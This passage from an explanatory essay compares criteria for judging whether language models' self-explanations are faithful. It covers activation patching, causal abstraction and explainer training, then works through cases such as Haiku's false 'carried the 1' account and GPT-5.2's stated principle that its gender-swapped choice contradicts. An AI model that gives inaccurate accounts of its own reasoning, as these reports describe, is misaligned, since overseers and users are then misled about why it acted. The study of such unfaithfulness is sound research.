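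Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a probe on the activations could still predict, to some extent, whether a film review was positive.

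To find out whether a model uses what it encodes, researchers can change the encoding. The standard method is activation patching, which Li and colleagues illustrate with capital cities:

1. Give the model the text "Paris is the capital of" and record its answer, France.
2. Give it "Rome is the capital of" and save its activations.
3. Run the Paris text again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those saved from the Rome text.
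4. Check whether the answer changes to Italy.

If it does, the activations at that place carried information about the city, and the model used it.

Causal abstraction extends this idea from single facts to whole accounts of how a network works. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat the account as a small program with its own variables, and match each variable to some part of the network. The account is right if swapping the values of its variables inside the network always has the effects that the program predicts. Formally, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets internal variables $I$ to values $i$,

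$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the program's values. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the program. The two answers rarely match for every intervention, so researchers report the share that match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

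A tiny network from the same paper shows why this is stricter than checking answers. The network has to output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes two internal numbers,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Someone might guess that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test this, run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but replace $h_1$ with its value from a run in which both inputs were 1, which is 0.60. If the guess is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false".

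But the guess was nearly right. The model stores each input in a combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and swapping these combinations instead of the separate numbers gives the predicted result every time. A failed test may therefore mean only that the researcher swapped the wrong values. Geiger and colleagues developed a method that searches for the right combinations automatically.

Patching activations is an intervention, just like deleting a word from a prompt. The mechanistic criterion is therefore a form of causal testing applied inside the model, where researchers can check claims about steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the written reasoning.

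This standard also faces the problem that interventions are hard to make precise, since almost any foreign activation will disturb a network somewhat, whatever it represents. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) distinguishes between "present", "attributed", "perturbable" and "causally used", and tests what happens when researchers confuse them. Small models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three of the models, this raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations they wrote afterwards almost never mentioned the expert. Did the models use their internal record of the cue when they wrote these explanations?

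In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Editing the activations along this direction shifted the model's word probabilities in the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had favoured. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the edits being compared differed in size, which weakens the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established that the models used the cue; they may still have used it.

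### Looking for Ingmar Bergman

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for free-text explanations, called *NeuroFaith*. It extracts the concepts that an explanation presents as important, checks each one against the model's activations, and scores the explanation by the share that pass:

$$F(x,e) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbb{I}_\Gamma(c_i) > 0\,\big]$$

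Here $c_1$ to $c_p$ are the concepts in explanation $e$, and $\mathbb{I}_\Gamma(c_i)$ is the importance of $c_i$ within $\Gamma$, the part of the network under study.

The *Persona* example comes from their paper. For two-step questions like this, they check only one concept, the intermediate fact, which here is Ingmar Bergman. A second language model reads the explanation and picks out the name. The researchers then take the activations at the end of the film's title and use a tool called Patchscopes to insert them into another prompt, where a language model describes them in words. If the name appears in at least one description, the explanation counts as faithful.

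The table covers the questions that the models answered correctly. The last three columns show how often the explanation named the right intermediate fact, how often the tool found the right fact in the activations, and how often the tool found the fact that the explanation had named, right or wrong.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Right fact in explanation | Right fact in activations | Explanation faithful |
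|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

Even when the answer was right, the tool found the right intermediate fact only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often took a shortcut, such as directly associating the film with the country. If so, many correct-sounding explanations are false. For at least 13% of the largest Gemma model's correct answers, the explanation named the right fact but the tool could not find that fact in the model's activations. Bhan and colleagues instead describe the gap as models knowing the right fact but failing to express it. This surely happens sometimes, but in their results for every model, the right fact appeared more often in the explanations than in the activations.

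The test can also count a factually wrong explanation as faithful, as it should. In at least 4% of the largest Gemma model's correct answers, the explanation named a wrong intermediate fact that the tool also found in the activations. For another correct answer, the activations pointed to Noam Chomsky, the person the question required, but the explanation named the linguist Morris Halle.

However, for two-step questions, this test checks only whether the model encodes the fact. A model could encode Bergman when it reads *Persona* and still answer "Sweden" without using that encoding. Finding no encoding of Bergman is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because the tool may have missed it. A better test would replace the encoding of Bergman with that of an Italian director and see whether the answer changed to Italy.

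Bhan and colleagues run a causal test on models that classify news articles and legal clauses. For each concept, such as "business", they find a direction that represents it by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. They then remove more and more of this direction from the model's activations and measure how the probability of its original answer changes. By this test, 96% of the concepts in Gemma 2 9B's explanations of its correct classifications were important for news articles, but only 56% for legal clauses. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87% for news articles and 95% for legal clauses.

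This score covers only the concepts that an explanation names, so an explanation could score 100% by citing one minor influence and leaving out the main one. Matton and colleagues' test also covers concepts that the explanation never mentions.

Bhan and colleagues also used the activations to improve explanations without further training. They computed the average difference between the model's activations after faithful and unfaithful explanations, and added it to the activations while the model explained its answers to two-step questions. By their own test, this made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

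### Training on labels from inside the model

If a tool can describe what happens inside a model, its descriptions can also serve as training labels. Li and colleagues ask a question $q$ about a target model $\mathcal{M}$, use an interpretability procedure $T$ to find the answer, and fine-tune an explainer model $\mathcal{E}$ to write that answer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E = T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

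This is low when the explainer gives a high probability to the procedure's answer, $E$. When a model explains itself, the explainer starts as a copy of the target. Training changes only the copy, so the labels stay valid, but the copy learns to describe the model as it was before training.

They trained explainers on three types of label: descriptions of features, outcomes of activation patching, and the effects of removing part of the input (input ablations). The features are directions in the target's activations. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature descriptions were written automatically and come from Neuronpedia, a public database. During training, they inserted each feature's direction into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word.

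For patching outcomes, a correct answer might be that the output would change to Italy, or that it would stay the same. For input ablations, the explainer has to say how the target would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint. The input-ablation labels come from changing the input, so they belong to the interventionist criterion.

The table shows how well different explainers described the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score is a language model's judgement of how closely the descriptions match the labels. The others measure how well one can use a description to predict where in a text a direction will be active. The direction can be one of the autoencoder's features, one of the model's full activations, or the difference between its activations on two similar texts. All scores are out of 100.

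| Explainer | Match with label | Prediction, features | Prediction, full activations | Prediction, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
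| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar direction in the training data and copies its label. Llama beat it easily on every measure, so it had learned more than a lookup table. With just 0.8% of the training data, Llama had already reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, while Qwen had reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

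The models also did better at explaining themselves in the other two tasks. This table shows how often the explainer's whole answer was correct:

| Target | Explainer | Patching outcomes | Input ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Itself, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
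| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Training helps. Before training, Qwen predicted for only 8.6% of the questions that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer for about half of them.

### Privileged access or a shared format?

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer with the same data can't. A more modest explanation for the feature descriptions is that the explaining model only needs activations similar to the target's. Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, and the two models' activations are about 97% similar. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57%, while Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43%. Llama 3.1 70B's score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when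 Li and colleagues first taught it to convert Llama 3.1 8B's activations into its own format.

All this suggests that an explainer needs to be able to read the activations, which is easiest when they are in its own format. Li and colleagues likewise find that explanations are generally better when the explainer's activations are similar to those of the model it explains. A developer could therefore use a closely related model as the explainer. The advantage seems to come from the shared format, which doesn't require the explainer to be the same model.

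The patching results depend surprisingly little on reading activations. When Li and colleagues hid the replacement activations from Qwen, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama scored with them. Much of Qwen's skill must come from the text and from what it had learned about its own typical responses. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. They found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well from the words of the input. A model can therefore learn to predict such labels without reading its own activations.

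The input ablations are better evidence of privileged access, because the explainer receives only text and has no foreign activations to decode. Qwen beat Llama at explaining Qwen by 25 percentage points. The most likely reason is that Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint by answering the question again. This counts as privileged access, but it doesn't require Qwen to know how the hint affected it. Other evidence is mixed. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-explanation when they trained models on claims about their behaviour, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models estimated the randomness setting of their own outputs no better than they estimated the setting of other models' outputs.

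A developer who wants explanations to depend on the model's internal state may have to train for this directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models given ordinary fine-tuning learned to write their reports without using the internal state they were supposed to report. Changing that state during training reduced the problem.

### Labels are only as good as the tools

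Any model trained this way will also learn from its tools' incorrect outputs. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score for matching the label. Only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer. In 43.5%, the label was vague or wrong, and most of the rest involved a mistake by the judge or a feature that was active too rarely to describe. One feature, for example, responds to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but the feature's label was about technical and computational terms.

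This example is also the best reply to the objection. If the errors in the labels are random, a model that learns the general pattern can be more accurate than the labels it trained on. Llama's descriptions did predict its features slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against 43.3). But systematic errors won't average out, and Li and colleagues examined only cases in which the explainer and the label disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake the two shared, and the explainer would have scored highly for it.

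*Dead Salmons* recommends also running every tool on a network with random weights. If the tool produces an equally good explanation there, its explanation of the real network deserves little credit. This check is easy to run and can expose a tool that finds patterns even in random networks, but it can't guarantee that an explanation that passes is true. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels work on the same principle.

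### Several mechanisms for one answer

A more basic problem is that the evidence may fit more than one mechanism. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, so if a researcher disables one component, another may take over. The output then stays the same, and the disabled component looks irrelevant. *Dead Salmons* cites exhaustive studies of small networks in which many incompatible accounts of the same behaviour passed the usual tests. High interchange intervention accuracy for one account therefore doesn't rule out equally high accuracy for an incompatible one.

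Geiger and colleagues found a mild version of this. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". An account in which the model represents the relation between the two words scored 100%. But when they looked more closely, they saw that the supposed representation of the relation was two representations, one for each word. A self-explanation based on the first account would have described a step that the model had not yet taken at that point.

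More varied interventions can eliminate some rival accounts, as the closer look did here. When several accounts survive, *Dead Salmons* suggests reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For a self-explanation, this could mean claiming only what the surviving accounts have in common. If the professor's opinion has a causal role in every surviving account of the invented model, the model can truthfully say that the opinion swayed it, even if nobody knows how. A more detailed explanation is more likely to go beyond the evidence.

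### Which level of description?

Even with perfect evidence, researchers would have to decide how finely to describe a network. With sparse autoencoders, for example, a single feature may split into several narrower ones depending on the settings, and there is no principled way to say which division is right. But many researchers assume that there is one true set of parts and that better tools will find it.

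Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different descriptions. A biologist, for example, can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each has real mechanisms. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention". This criterion is still objective, because once someone has fixed the behaviour, the kind of description and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact.

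But this reply makes the mechanistic criterion less independent than its strongest supporters would like. If usefulness for prediction and intervention determines the right level of description, the other two criteria help decide what counts as a good mechanistic explanation. And if prediction is the only goal, examining the model's internals may not be worthwhile. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that recent experiments found no predictive gain from access to activations.

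### Correct but unreadable

A complete account of how a model computed an answer would be useless to most readers. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues used has about 131,000 features for each layer of a fairly small model, and some mechanisms may be too spread out to locate. *Dead Salmons* warns that a large explanation may be correct and still give no insight, because people can hold only a handful of interacting parts in mind. A short explanation can also be correct without giving insight. For example, a doctor might learn that replacing the activations at one word would change the model's diagnosis, but still not know why the model made that diagnosis.

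Under causal abstraction, an account can leave out nearly everything about a network and still be right about the few variables it includes. For example, "I identified the director and then recalled his country" is short enough to read, and patching can test it. But a model's real computation may not have a summary that is both short and accurate. If it combines hundreds of weak influences, any readable explanation will be only roughly faithful.

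Madsen and colleagues, from the company Guide Labs, try to avoid this by building the explanation into the model. Their Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts with human-readable names just before its output. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible next word $y$ is a sum of contributions $\phi_c(y)$ from the concepts and a remainder $\rho(y)$:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

The contributions are part of the computation, so they always match how much each concept in the layer adds to the score. On average, the model performs within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

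This answers the objection only for the last step. The formula doesn't explain how the model arrived at its concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" might carry information about gender. The formula would then give the concept's exact contribution to the output, but a reader wouldn't suspect that gender had played a part.

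## Cases on which the criteria give different verdicts

Steerling-8B gives an exact figure for how much its "sports" concept added to an answer. This figure does well under the mechanistic criterion, but badly under the simulatability criterion if the concept also carries information about gender. Such conflicts have different sources, which six cases help to distinguish. Here, the interventionist criterion covers only changes to the prompt, because the mechanistic criterion already covers changes to activations.

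### The professor's opinion

In the invented example, an explanation that cites only facts from the question and omits the professor's opinion is unfaithful under all three criteria. It doesn't help a reader predict what the model would do without the opinion, it omits the factor with the largest known effect, and it leaves out the steps inside the network by which the opinion affected the answer.

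The criteria agree here only because the evaluator already knows about the professor. An evaluator who never removed the opinion might find nothing wrong.

Parcalabescu and Frank object to tests of this kind, arguing that nobody should expect a model to mention a cue it didn't recognise. That is a good reason not to call the omission a lie, but the explanation is still wrong about why the model chose B, even if the model couldn't have done better.

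If the model instead admits that the opinion swayed it, the explanation is clearly faithful to its general tendency. Its faithfulness in a single run is harder to judge. About 6 of the 27 B answers would have been B without the opinion, so the admission looks false in those runs. But the opinion may still have produced those answers, even though the facts would have led the model to B in its absence. Only evidence from inside the model could show whether it did.

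### Two cues that each suffice

Suppose a prompt contains a professor's opinion ($A$) and a leaked answer key ($B$), and both point to option D. The model chooses D if it sees at least one of them, so its choice follows the function "A or B":

| Opinion ($A$) | Answer key ($B$) | Model chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Absent | Present | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Yes |
| Absent | Absent | No |

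When both cues are in the prompt, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. A test that removes one cue at a time therefore gives each an effect of zero. This could be a serious problem in training. If the prompt already contained the answer key and the trainers inserted the opinion, Cheah and colleagues' reward would go to an explanation that did not mention the opinion.

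Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that overdetermination affects most causal research on neural networks, which relies on an idea that David Lewis made precise in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither.

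Lewis allowed a cause to work through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. This handles the version in which Billy holds back because Suzy has already thrown. Once her rock is in the air, the breaking depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. But a chain is no help when both rocks hit together. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation does better, because it lets us change some of the surrounding circumstances before testing a cause. If we take away the answer key, the choice depends on the opinion:

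$$Y(A{=}1, B{=}0) = 1, \qquad Y(A{=}0, B{=}0) = 0$$

The opinion therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the key. Halpern and Pearl restrict which circumstances one may change, because otherwise far too much would count as a cause. In Halpern's later version, the two cues together are the cause, and each cue is part of it.

So a good interventionist test would require the explanation to name both cues. But naming both isn't enough for a reader who wants to predict the model. Suppose a simulator has to predict the answer after someone removes the opinion, the key, or both, and takes each explanation at its word:

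| Explanation | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | – |
| "The facts favour D" | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| "I followed the professor" | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| "I needed both the professor and the key" | 1 of 3 | −1 |
| "Either one would have been enough" | 3 of 3 | 1 |

A vaguer statement, such as "the professor and the key both influenced me", names the right causes but could easily lead a reader to the fourth line of the table, so the explanation also has to say how the cues combine.

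Shapley values, on which Parcalabescu and Frank's measure CC-SHAP relies, have the same gap. The Shapley value of a cue is its average effect when one adds it to every possible selection of the other cues. With two cues,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The answer key also gets ½, so this method finds both causes. But each cue would still get ½ if the model needed both to choose D, so a reader can't tell from the values alone whether one cue would have been enough.

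The mechanistic verdict depends on how the two cues produced the answer, which the table of answers doesn't show. If both cues pushed the model towards D, "I followed the professor" is incomplete. But the model may have read the opinion first and then not used the key, in which case the explanation is right. Philosophers call this second case preemption, and Mueller counts the backup components inside language models as examples. Mueller says that disabling components is enough to reveal which one was active, but this holds only if the backup is imperfect.

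A test that removes one cue at a time can miss both cues even when they are only partly redundant. This matters because exact redundancy may be rare in neural networks, where effects vary by degree. Mueller accepts that effects in a network usually add up, and that in 2024 nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Suppose the log-odds of choosing D are −2 without a cue, and each cue adds 4. The probability of D is then 12% with no cue, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Removing both cues lowers the probability by 88 percentage points, but removing either one lowers it by only 12, so a test with a cut-off of, say, 20 points would miss both.

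The best remedy is to insert cues as well as remove them. Adding either cue to a prompt with neither changes the answer, so insertion reveals both. If the answer changes only when both cues are present, removing either one from a prompt with both reveals its effect, but inserting one alone does not. Testing every combination is more thorough, but ten cues already require 1,024 versions of a prompt.

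### Carrying the one

In a study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway roughly estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method gives the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart.

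When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation too, and found the same pathways as before.

The method Haiku described would have worked. Write the tens digits as $t_1$ and $t_2$ and the last digits as $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let the carry $c$ be 1 if $u_1 + u_2$ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The school method gives

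$$10\,(t_1 + t_2 + c) + (u_1 + u_2 - 10c) = 10\,(t_1 + t_2) + u_1 + u_2$$

which is the correct sum for every pair of numbers. Anyone who believes the explanation will therefore predict Haiku's answer to any sum that it gets right. Under Chen and colleagues' measure of precision, the explanation gets full marks. It gets no credit for a simulatability gain, because a simulator that can add didn't need it. If the simulator was already right every time, NSG is 0/0.

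Changing the prompt doesn't show that the explanation is false either. Every digit the explanation mentions affects the answer, as it would if the explanation were true. The carry isn't in the prompt, so nobody can change it without also changing the numbers.

Mistakes could reveal which method a model uses. Forgetting to carry makes the answer 10 too low, and only on sums that have a carry, while a poor estimate can make the answer too high or too low on any sum. For example, if the estimate for 32 + 41 came out at 79, the nearest number ending in 3 would be 83 instead of 73. But if a model makes very few mistakes, a simulator has little evidence of which method it uses.

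The two methods would give different answers if a researcher changed the right representation inside the network. Suppose the researcher replaced Haiku's representation of "6 plus 9" with that of "1 plus 2". The school method would give 83, because the last digit would become 3 and there would be no carry. The method that Lindsey and colleagues found would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. They did a similar swap while the model was predicting the year in a citation, and replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the representation sets the last digit, but the swap doesn't test the carry because both pairs have a carry of 1.

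Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether the neurons for the last digit in Llama 3 8B also pass on the carry. They gave the model 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced those neurons' activity with their activity during 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the neurons passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism probably handles carries.

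#### Is it true at a coarser level?

A defender of Haiku could say that its explanation is correct but leaves out detail, as any short explanation must. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system is doing and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the hardware. "I added the two numbers" is true of Haiku at the computational level. Part of its explanation is also true at the algorithmic level, since it did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

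The defence works better for some other models. Baeumel and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Swapping the units group could change only the last digit of an answer, for example from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of sums for units and 33% for tens, so the separation is far from perfect. Still, "I added each column separately" would be a fair summary of how this model adds.

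*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also found that probes could read carries from a model's activations, though a probe's success doesn't show that the model used the carries.

However, "I carried the 1" names a particular step rather than describing the computation coarsely, and Lindsey and colleagues found a different step. Unlike leaving a step out, adding one that never happened makes a summary false. The explanation would be true if some part of Haiku played the role of the carry, so that changing it changed the tens digit as the school method predicts. Such a part could exist, because their diagram of the computation is only partial, but nothing they report suggests that it does.

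Researchers' own descriptions raise the same question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that the so-called "addition circuit" is several parallel computations, each ambiguous until combined with the others. Some rival accounts may also be compatible. Researchers had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", with neurons that respond to patterns such as a result between 900 and 999. In a small exploratory analysis, Baeumel and colleagues found the neuron for that range in the group tied to the hundreds digit, where it may simply detect that the first digit is 9.

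According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku probably made this mistake because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. Jack Lindsey told *Scientific American* that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either. If so, their explanations are also unfaithful.

### A lookup table and a rule

Two hypothetical models add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. One uses the school method, while the other looks up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 sums. They give identical replies to every prompt, and when asked how they got an answer, both say that they added the columns and carried the 1. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar thought experiment famous in 1981, with a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

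No test that only changes inputs can tell these models apart. Call the models $f$ and $g$, and let $T$ be any test that scores an explanation $e$ by comparing it with a model's replies to a set of prompts $X$. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every prompt, then

$$T\big(e, \{(x, f(x)) : x \in X\}\big) = T\big(e, \{(x, g(x)) : x \in X\}\big)$$

Testing more prompts wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the argument already covers every prompt. They must get the same score under the simulatability and interventionist criteria. Under the mechanistic criterion, the first is faithful and the second is false, since the second model has no carry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success under the first two criteria "behavioural faithfulness", which requires only the same outputs. Their "explanatory faithfulness" also requires the explanation's steps to match the model's internal states. *From Mechanistic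 to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) applies a related argument to science. Two models could match a natural phenomenon on every input even if only one of them shares its internal structure. Scores for how reliable a model is and how well an explanation describes that model wouldn't show which one does. Scientists need knowledge of the structure from another source, which they can, for example, build into the model. Developers of language models are in a better position because they can inspect the internals of both the table and the rule.

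A model that reliably adds 20-digit numbers must have some general procedure, because there are about $10^{40}$ pairs of such numbers, far too many to store in a table. Tests on new inputs can therefore provide excellent evidence that a model follows a rule, but they are much weaker evidence of which rule it follows, as Haiku's case shows. They can also expose a model's false claim to follow a rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits than its training had covered, even after its internal representation of the digits had improved. If that model had said that it carries the 1, a reader would have wrongly expected it to manage longer sums.

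The difference between a table and a rule also depends partly on the level of description. Haiku has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as most people have, so its procedure contains a small table. But the difference matters once someone edits the model. Changing "6 plus 9" in the model that uses the school method changes at least 200 answers, whereas changing one entry in the large table changes only one. The explanation would be false even if nobody ever edited the model, though a defender of simulatability could then reasonably say that it told users all they needed to know.

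### A principle that GPT-5.2 didn't keep

In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a self-driving car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people, and that pedestrians deserve special protection. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

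Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. Mayne and colleagues attribute the phrase "principle of not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the transcripts they print, Claude used it. GPT-5.2's wording is slightly weaker because it includes "generally", which allows exceptions, but nothing it said suggests that the pedestrians' gender could be a reason for one.

The explanation is unfaithful under the simulatability criterion because all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading it. A reader given "I spare the women" instead would have predicted both choices correctly.

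The interventionist verdict is less certain than it looks, because the researchers recorded only one answer to each version, and GPT-5.2 may have no stable preference. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, it said that it was choosing "arbitrarily". Running each version 20 times would help show whether its preference is stable. If GPT-5.2 continued 18 times in the original and twice after the swap, gender would clearly matter and the explanation would have left it out. If it continued 10 times in each, it would be choosing at random, and the principle it gave would play no part in the choice. If it continued 18 times in each, the explanation would be mostly right and the published example a chance result. Claude's matching choices make a chance result only slightly less likely, because the researchers picked this example from thousands of pairs.

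Even if gender influences the model's choice, the stated principle may have influenced it too. Suppose that, inside the model, sparing the women adds 2 points to an option and not swerving adds 1. In the original dilemma, both considerations favour continuing, which wins by 3 to 0. After the swap, sparing the women favours swerving, which wins by 2 to 1. Because the principle added its point both times, the explanation would pass a mechanistic test that checks only the considerations it names, but it would fail one that also looks for omissions, since it left out the stronger consideration. Nobody has published evidence of which considerations influenced the choice inside GPT-5.2.

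### A policy learned from a description

A bank trains a model to reject loan applicants who earn less than $20,000 a year. It also trains the model on a manual that states this rule. When an applicant who earns $18,000 asks why the model rejected her, it repeats what the manual says.

This explanation is faithful under all three criteria. A reader can predict the model's other decisions from it, raising the applicant's income to $22,000 reverses the decision, and we can suppose the model compares incomes with $20,000 internally. But the model took the explanation from the manual, not from that comparison. Another model that had read the manual could have written it. If the bank later raises the threshold to $25,000 and forgets to update the manual, the model will tell someone who earns $23,000 that it rejected him for earning less than $20,000.

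Researchers can test where an explanation comes from by changing the model's internal state and seeing whether the explanation changes too. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), for instance, researchers replaced an internal pattern for "soccer" with one for "rugby", and Claude then reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The bank's model would fail a test like this.

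It seems better to call the bank model's explanation faithful but fragile than to call it unfaithful. The definition of faithfulness that Parcalabescu and Frank accept requires only that an explanation describe the decision accurately. Someone who has learned from a textbook how eyes work can describe her own eyes accurately without examining them. Parcalabescu and Frank do note that a model's answers and explanations may not share parameters, and they admit it's unclear how different the processes that produce them can be before an explanation stops being faithful. The bank model's explanation is fragile because, without a link to the decision, there is less reason to expect it to stay true when the model changes.

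### What the disagreements are about

| Case and explanation | Simulatability | Interventionist | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion, omitted | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Professor's opinion, admitted | Faithful | Faithful overall, unclear for some single runs | Probably faithful in most B runs |
| Two cues, "either would have been enough" | Faithful | Unfaithful if one removes cues singly, faithful if one also removes them together | Depends on whether the model can use each cue |
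| Haiku, "carried the 1" | Predicts correct sums but adds no gain | Faithful | Unfaithful about the carry |
| Lookup table, "carried the 1" | Same as for a real rule | Same as for a real rule | Unfaithful |
| GPT-5.2, staying on course | Unfaithful | Unfaithful if the gender swap reliably changes the choice | Unknown |
| Bank's rule, from the manual | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful if the model applies the rule internally |

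Some of these disagreements are about facts. More runs would show whether gender affects GPT-5.2's choice. Examining a model's internals would show whether GPT-5.2's stated principle had any influence, and what role the professor played in a single run. People who use different criteria can agree on what evidence would settle these questions, even if they can't yet obtain it.

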